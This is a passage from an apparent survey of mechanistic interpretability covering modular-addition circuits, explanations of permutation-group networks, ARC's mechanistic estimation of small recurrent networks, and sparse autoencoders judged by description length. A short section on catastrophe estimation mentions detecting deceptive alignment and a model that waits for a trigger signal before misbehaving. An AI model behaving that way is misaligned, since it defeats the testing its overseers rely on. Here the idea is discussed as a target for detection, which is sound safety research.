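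These two algorithms do not cover all the networks that learn modular addition, so the trigonometric explanation has a limited scope. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with varying strengths of attention, and only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Other networks used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

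Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. In one pizza network, a group of neurons with k = 15 favours answers spaced about 4 apart (59/15). Other groups favour answers with different spacings, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. This description covers more networks because it leaves out how each group computes which answers to favour. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) keeps more of that detail and classifies the shapes that the activations trace out as the inputs vary. Under its model of the neurons, the first layer always produces either a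 torus (the surface of a ring) or the pizza's disc.

### How the neurons compute an integral

In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, give or take half a turn, so the network has to double it. Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP does this when they recorded its output for every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, object that such a record is as long as the behaviour it describes and gives no insight into the neurons. They set out to explain how the MLP doubles the angle.

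They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own angle φ. Its input is largest when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, which φ determines. The neuron's effect on the score of an answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the angle on the output side is twice the angle on the input side. The angles of the neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is the same for all of them, the neurons at one frequency together approximate

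∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over the full circle from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs.

We can show this by measuring φ from the midpoint's direction, using θ = φ + w(a + b)/2. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero because it has opposite signs on either side of θ = 0. The cosine part integrates to ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), because the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ is ⅔.

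A network has finitely many neurons, so it computes a sum instead of an integral. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its weights set the width, and its activation contributes to the height. When c is the right answer, the integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons, one of them lined up with the midpoint, would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693. Yip and colleagues' main network has 512 neurons shared among four frequencies.

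Their analysis also resolved a puzzle about the scores. In the complete pizza network, the clock formula fits the scores better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Anyone judging by the scores alone would have picked the wrong mechanism. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2, and found that the contribution of the absolute-value half fits the pizza formula with an R² of 0.99. The discrepancy comes from a weaker signal at twice each neuron's main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

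−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For nearly opposite numbers, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term raises the score of the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest. For equal numbers, it lowers that score. The total therefore depends less on a − b and looks more like the output of the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had already found circles with this effect but thought they contributed little to the network's predictions.

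### Checking the integral without trying every input

Yip and colleagues wanted a check whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. No check can be faster than this in general, because any check has to read the weights. A check this fast cannot run the MLP on every pair of inputs, which modulo 59 would mean computing 3,481 × 512, or about 1.8 million, neuron activations. The target for the integral was a number of steps proportional to 512 + 59. As in the max-finding study, the researchers measured understanding by the time saved.

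They reached it with an argument about slopes. For the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the curve being integrated never has a slope steeper than 2. At any point in a rectangle, the height is therefore wrong by at most twice the distance from that point to the angle at which the neuron evaluates the curve. Adding up these errors gives a bound that holds for all values of a, b and c. They also add an allowance for neurons whose output angle is not exactly double their input angle.

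The resulting bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70 for the four frequencies. These bounds are informative because they are below 1, the error of an explanation that always predicts zero. But Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that the actual errors were only 0.03 to 0.05. They say the bounds are loose because they do not completely understand the integration. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel, but nobody has a fast way to calculate by how much.

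The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The bound does not cover the other half of the ReLU, the neurons' constant terms or the paths that bypass the MLP, so it does not yet guarantee anything about the network's answers. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. In those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies, and the median bound for those frequencies was 47% of the error from predicting zero. The account seems to describe many of the networks that learn the task, but not all of them.

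### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining elements in which every element can be undone. Another group operation combines two rearrangements of five objects by performing one and then the other. The 120 possible rearrangements, called permutations, form the group S₅. The two inconsistent explanations mentioned earlier both concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained to combine these permutations.

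Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the trigonometric algorithm to other groups. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In modular addition these are rotation matrices, with sines and cosines as their entries. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. Scores computed from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores.

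Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. On their account, each neuron tests a simple fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves object 1 to position 5. The combined permutation does this exactly when the first permutation moves object 1 to some position j and the second moves whatever is at j to position 5. The neuron gives the first permutation a value that depends on where it moves object 1, and the second a value that depends on which position it moves to position 5. The two values cancel if these positions match, so if the neuron fires, the combined permutation cannot move object 1 to position 5. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any permutation. The sets of permutations that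 receive the same value are called cosets. Stander and colleagues argued that the scores fit Chughtai and colleagues' formula because counting shared cosets produces a similar pattern.

Interventions on 128 networks supported this. Reversing the sign of one permutation's values reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both made no difference, as expected if only the cancellation matters. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account does not predict.

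*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step as a black box, as in modular addition. Stander and colleagues had not said which of the many possible sets of cancelling values the network uses, and many of those sets would give wrong answers.

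In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. For the main representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. It also explains why networks learn this representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The other needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

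Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of accuracy for 100 trained networks. If their own explanation held exactly, a network that was right on one input would, by symmetry, be right on all 14,400. Their program therefore checks one input on an idealised network, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these lacked some of the pairs or broke the symmetry in another way. A program based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either.

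The zeros are weaker evidence than the successes, because Wu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own theory and acknowledge that a better translation of the coset explanation into a proof might have done better. With interventions, success is the weaker evidence, because a result that can refute one explanation by failing may fit several by succeeding. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of Chughtai and colleagues' account. It proves, for an idealised training process, that each neuron almost always settles on a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones.

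*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) opens with this dispute. Both explanations had passed peer review, and people deciding whether to rely on such work in medicine or finance could not have known which to trust. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines for auditors. The platform would have drawn attention to Stander and colleagues' failure to find the matrix multiplication. It is less clear that the guidelines would have helped, since the current examples include testing explanations with ablations and other interventions, and both teams had already used ablations. Wu and colleagues made progress by finding structure that both teams had missed and by using a test that gives a low score to an incomplete explanation.

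## Estimating the accuracy of tiny recurrent networks from their weights

ARC expects provable guarantees to be unworkable for large networks, so it tries to estimate a network's performance accurately instead of proving a lower bound on it. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) goes further and, for a network trained to reach a low loss, treats a *mechanistic estimate* of that loss as the explanation of the network. Such an estimate is deduced from the weights instead of measured on sampled inputs.

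### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known outputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, since there is no structural reason to change it. This gives an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 on every input, a mechanistic estimator needs an explanation of why to get the right answer.

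The estimator assumes there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. Mathematicians reason this way about π. They can't prove that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives a best guess of 1/10, which they would revise if someone found a pattern. A mechanistic estimate can therefore be wrong, unlike a valid proof.

People don't need to understand the explanation either. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation is formal text that an algorithm takes as input, and it may be as long and as incomprehensible as the network. In Erasmus and colleagues' terms, ARC wants an explanation but doesn't need an interpretation.

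In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) made such an estimate for a max-finding transformer like those Gross and colleagues studied. The network received ten different numbers from 1 to 64. For each possible largest number, Wu's program tracks the distributions of the attention scores, the attention shares and the answer scores, in that order. It stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the values. When it combines quantities whose relationship is unknown, it treats them as independent. The program estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. For inputs of this length, the cubic proof guaranteed only about 91% accuracy.

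But a nearly perfect network is an easy test. Wu also made the network less accurate by adding random noise to all its weights, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates for these networks were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

### Squared error and surprise

In ARC's practical test, a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy passes if its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error of random sampling with the same amount of compute. For a network with accuracy p, sampling N random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For p = 0.953 and N = 10,000, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. Because a single estimate can be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of a network, which it gets by adding noise to the weights or by retraining from different random starting points.

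The stricter test, *surprise accounting*, measures how surprising a network's performance still is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The sum resembles the two-part code. The surprise of the explanation measures, in bits, the coincidences it relies on, such as a weight that happens to have the right sign. Steps that would work for any weights add nothing to the surprise.

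ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have produced either answer, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, each TRUE now adds only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the total, including that bit, falls to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, and checking this takes another 22 bits, one for each pair of corresponding parts. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains in the outputs and the total is 23 bits.

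ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Keeping the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, applies ten bits of optimisation. For ordinary training the number is hard to determine, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. By this standard a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Wu did not calculate the total surprise for the max-finding estimate, but strongly suspected that it would exceed the limit.

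### The 10-parameter network

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads one number at a time and updates its neurons with the same weights at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + v xₜ).

Here xₜ is the number the network reads at step t, hₜ is the list of activations before that step, and W and v are weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns the activations into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

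The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handcrafted version that is always right. Its input weights are 1 and −1, and each neuron has a weight of −1 from itself and 1 from the other neuron. After the network reads both numbers, the activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 3 and 5, the activations are 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. The score for position 0 is the first activation minus the second, and the score for position 1 is the reverse. Position 0 scores 2 and position 1 scores −2, so the network correctly picks position 0, which holds the 3.

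The trained network does almost the same thing with slightly imperfect weights. ARC first rescales the neurons so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1, which does not change the outputs. The difference between the two scores is then

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. There the coefficients should be equal, and in the trained network they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

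The network's answer therefore changes along a line whose slope is a₀/a₁ instead of 1. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half that amount in radians, so each of the two wedges contains a sliver of wrong answers about 1/2¹² radians wide. Together the slivers take up 1/2¹¹ radians. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is this angle divided by a full turn:

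1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000.

The measured error rate is very close to this estimate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision, while the deduction takes a few arithmetic operations.

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 bits |
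| Near-equality of the coefficients in 2 wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation is almost exact, so the explanation leaves very little surprise. ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation used in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, but is comfortable calling the result a full understanding.

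"The network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign" is a good compressed abstraction of this network, but it is wrong about one input in 13,000. The longer explanation also includes the error rate and the fact that the errors occur among pairs of nearly equal numbers.

### The 32-parameter network

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. For this network, ARC no longer considers checking the linear regions one at a time an adequate explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer sequences the checks would soon involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

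ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. In the handcrafted 10-parameter network, for example, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the activations of the two neurons and reverses the signs of the scores, so if the network's answers are right for positive x₀, they are also right for negative x₀. In a trained network such symmetries are only approximate, so treating matching regions as identical reduces both computation and surprise but introduces some error.

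ARC made two estimates for the 32-parameter network, using different symmetries and different amounts of compute. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it was for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better handcrafted network, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### The 432-parameter network

The third network is 95.3% accurate. It has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so it has far too many regions to check, even using symmetries. ARC looked for meaningful quantities in its activations and found some in a group of neurons that receive almost no input from the rest of the network.

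Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of their previous activations, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. Neuron 7 subtracts the new number from the same sum, while neuron 6 subtracts it from neuron 2's previous activation alone. With idealised weights, the numbers 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9 would produce these activations:

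| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the running maximum (or to zero, if every number so far is negative). Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of that maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest one, using what ARC calls a leave-one-out maximum. When the network reads −0.3, neuron 6 leaves out 1.2 and compares −0.3 with 0.5. The difference between neurons 7 and 6 is then 0.7, the gap between the largest number and the second-largest. The difference is zero when the omitted number is not the largest, as in the last row. Neuron 1 combines the other four to leave out the number two places before the latest.

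ARC extended this pattern by hand to build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 99% accuracy. It has 22 neurons, more than the trained network whose features inspired it, but it is more accurate and the idea behind it is much easier to state.

The handcrafted network is therefore a poor guide to the trained network's mistakes. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of inputs and the handcrafted one on about 1%, so the handcrafted network gets the right answer on at least three quarters of the inputs where the trained network fails. Using it to estimate the trained network's error rate would give about a fifth of the true value. Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition had the same defect, since it achieved a lower loss than the network it described. A high score on the task shows that an abstraction contains a good algorithm, but to be faithful to the network's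 behaviour, the abstraction must also give the same answers as the network when the network is wrong.

The handcrafted network may also have its own source of error, because the maxima in the table never go below zero and so can't represent a negative second-largest number. The second-largest of ten normal draws is negative with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, which is close to the handcrafted network's error rate.

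The explanation's mechanistic faithfulness is also in doubt. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handcrafted one. Five of the 16 have the simple connections just described, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. Even those five follow the formulas only approximately, and the errors grow as the features become more complicated. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it has not used it to produce an adequate estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that produces one as efficiently as sampling does.

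### Replies to the challenge

One reader of ARC's post found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This combination fitted the activations with an R² of 0.992. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern and had not examined most of the other neurons.

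Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that removing almost any part of it greatly reduced the accuracy, so an explanation cannot ignore the dense neurons as spare capacity. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the accuracy rose to 100%. The trained network's errors therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which should make no difference, and the clean algorithm describes the network well only when those numbers are set to zero. Keane also found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

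A commenter asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then broke the computation into linear steps, one set for each pair of positions, but was not sure that this answered the request. The replies explain the network much better, but they do not give an estimate that competes with sampling. When ARC announced a contest for random networks later in 2026, it still described the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

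### The matching sampling principle

ARC nevertheless conjectures that a good enough mechanistic estimate always exists. According to its *matching sampling principle*, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights, such that for any number of samples N the estimator

- takes about as long as running the network N times,
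- has a squared error of at most σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the network's output, and
- works mechanistically.

The explanation could satisfy these conditions by just stating the answer. ARC's full version prevents this by dividing the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator receives a random context and has to give the average output over all remainders. The error only has to be small on average over contexts, but there can be far too many contexts for a short explanation to list the answers.

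The argument for the principle is that large deviations from a sensible guess have causes. Suppose a circuit looks as if it should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time, and the gap is too large to be chance. Perhaps several gates share an input, which makes their outputs correlated, and the explanation can point this out. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. That fact has no further explanation, but once the estimator knows which bits matter, it can try every combination and do at least as well as sampling.

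The principle is still a conjecture, and its third condition relies on a term that ARC hasn't defined. Even if true, the principle would guarantee only that an explanation exists. ARC has a more useful version in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the time training takes.

So far the clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses a method called cumulant propagation, which carries averages, variances and higher-order correlations from one layer to the next without running the network on any input. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of compute budgets and sometimes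 needed less than a hundredth of the compute for the same accuracy.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and it relies on the weights being random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) says that specific complicated correlations can become much more important in a trained network, and that the estimator would probably need advice about which ones to track. The 432-parameter network is small, but it is trained and reuses the same weights at every step, so the method's success on random networks doesn't carry over to it.

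### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

ARC is mainly interested in estimating the probability of events that are too rare to sample, which it calls *low-probability estimation*. A developer might have a program that recognises catastrophic outputs and want to train a model until such outputs are extremely unlikely. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately with about three million runs in total.

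The random-network method already shows some of this advantage. Using about as much compute as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. ARC hopes eventually to train models directly against such estimates, which could reveal deceptive alignment even in a model that behaved well on every training input.

The estimate then depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that waits for a particular signal before misbehaving could produce this kind of correlation. A proof would have to allow for that possibility, which would loosen its bound, while a mechanistic estimate leaves the correlation out unless the explanation includes it.

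*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, proposes watching for this structure as training creates it, because the finished weights could hide it the way cryptographers can disguise a program. It also acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". However, a summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The approach shares the main commitment of functional recovery, since every error affects the number being estimated. But someone could have an accurate estimate of how often a network fails without knowing which inputs cause the failures, or anything else about the network.

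In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director distinguishes two bets behind the programme. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

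## Choosing an explanation by its description length

ARC counts bits to judge whether an explanation is complete, and it accepts explanations that nobody can read. Other researchers use bit counts to choose between explanations meant for people to read. Most of this work concerns sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

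### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and has more concepts than neurons, so the directions overlap on the same neurons. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

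A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions. Its encoder takes a list of activations x and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

Here σ is a function such as ReLU that sets most of the numbers to zero. The result z is the sparse code, and the features with nonzero entries are active. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its entry in the code:

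x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z),

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes that are not sparse. S(z) is often the sum of the entries, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. Some SAEs have no penalty and simply keep the k largest entries. Older dictionary methods searched for the best code for each activation separately, which, as Barez and colleagues note, is too slow for modern language models. The encoder predicts the code in one step.

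Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3.2, 4). The first two directions reproduce it exactly, with entries of 3.2 and 4. The third direction alone, with an entry of 5, gives (3, 4), which has a squared error of 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the exact code has a loss of 0.72 and the approximate one a loss of 0.54. Training minimizes this loss, so it favors the code with one active feature and a small error. An SAE is therefore a compressed abstraction of the activations, and x − x̂ is its residual.

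### Counting the bits

Researchers usually treat sparsity as a substitute for interpretability, because they can't easily train an SAE on human ratings. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that description length, of which sparsity is only one part, is a better substitute. Sparsity alone favours enormous dictionaries. If the dictionary had a separate entry for every activation in the dataset, each code would have just one active feature, but the dictionary would only be a list of the data.

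Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending the activations to a friend as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a sparse code for each activation. With enough data, the cost of the decoder becomes negligible. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each value takes B bits, the length of one code is at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D),

where log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which feature is active. A larger dictionary usually reduces L₀ but makes each active feature more expensive to name. With B = 7, the formula gives these lengths for GPT-2:

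| Description of the activations | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives the last figure as 13,993. In the comments on the forum version, an author explained that this comes from multiplying the 1,999 bits that name the feature by the 7 bits for its value, whereas the formula adds them. The published SAE has the shortest description under either calculation.

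The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations. The residual, which is the part the SAE misses, is roughly a quarter of the size of the original activations (√0.07 ≈ 0.26), so at the same precision each of its 768 numbers needs about 5.1 bits instead of 7. Describing the residual would therefore add roughly 3,900 bits, bringing the total to about 5,300, which is almost as long as the raw activations. Nearly all the reduction in length in this example comes from leaving out the residual.

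### When the sparsest code is not the shortest

A short code can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require *independent additivity*, which means that people must be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study their interactions. The requirement excludes elaborate nonlinear decoders, which might compress the activations further but would entangle the features. It also means a code's length is the sum of the lengths for the separate features.

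Suppose two binary features, A and B, are each on for half the inputs. An SAE can represent them separately, or use one feature for "only A", another for "only B" and a third for "both". The three-feature version never has more than one feature active, so it is always sparser. Whether it also has a shorter description depends on how often A and B occur together.

| Case | Features | Average number active | Bits |
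|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | A, B | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| | Only A, only B, both | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| A and B together on 45% of inputs | A, B | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| | Only A, only B, both | 0.55 | 1.57 |
| Half the inputs contain animals, and half of those are birds | Bird, other animal | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| | Animal, then bird if there is an animal | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The probabilities are invented, but the cases and formulas come from Ayonrinde and colleagues. When A and B are independent, the third feature makes the code sparser but longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the less useful features in real SAEs, such as the dozens that one SAE learned for the letter P in different contexts. In the last case, training an ordinary SAE favors the flat code because it is sparser. The hierarchical code is shorter because it includes information about birds only when there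 is an animal.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes and sparsities on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to see what the shortest code looks like. They compared SAEs with the same mean squared error on held-out images, 0.0150, and rounded the code entries to about 5 bits. Small dictionaries with many active features learned fragments of digits, while very large dictionaries with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

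Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, so the result is encouraging. But the SAEs described images rather than a network's activations, and the judgement that strokes are more meaningful came from looking at the features. The paper also notes that the outcome depends partly on the dataset and the allowed error.

### Does the shortest code find the right features?

Nobody knows the correct list of features for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained an SAE that allowed only 5 active features, and it learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together. Its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the 50 true features under the same limit. The two SAEs have equally large dictionaries and equally sparse codes, so the description-length formula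 gives them the same length.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar signs of mixing in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. The mixing also affects concepts that rarely occur together. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show why a good compressor merges concepts. In their simplified model, when there are three concepts and room for only two features, merging concept i into the feature for concept j reduces the error if j appears more often with i than without it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the same point with an example from language. Someone with a very small vocabulary might define the word "sidewalktree"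 to save space.

According to *A Testable Theory*, larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that there is a single right size. They trained a second SAE on the features of the first and found, for example, that a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest either looking for a different method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

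We also lack a reliable automatic test of which features are more readable. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine existing metrics on SAEs trained on Gemma against the principle that an SAE allowed more active features and more error should be able to keep its concepts more separate. None of the metrics clearly followed this pattern. The worst, an expensive metric that uses a language model as a judge, ordered 89% of the relevant pairs backwards. This evidence against the metrics is not conclusive, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each level of error and sparsity, and a trained SAE may fall short of that.

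Description length has been more useful for choosing the kind of dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, grouped directions into blocks that switch on together, so that one feature can represent a range of related values. On the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the features typically had two to four dimensions. For language models, *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* proposes using description length to choose between equally sparse and accurate codes that one dictionary gives for the same activation. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) limits the entropy of the code during training, which avoids training many SAEs and selecting one afterwards.

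### Compression that leaves the outputs unchanged

All these methods tolerate some error. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from a stricter ideal. They require every explanation to be accurate and look for the simplest one. Statisticians trade accuracy against length because their data are noisy, but a network's function is known exactly. Their method, *compressive refinement*, redraws the network as a diagram of simpler parts that computes the same function and takes fewer bits to describe.

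Their example is a linear classifier that uses 64 input features to score two animals and two colours. A diagram of it has boxes, which contain weights, and wires, which connect the boxes. Describing the diagram takes 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour boxes share a hidden layer | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
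| Only the animal box reads the hidden layer | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |
| One box for animals and one for colours | 128 | 7 | 1,136 |

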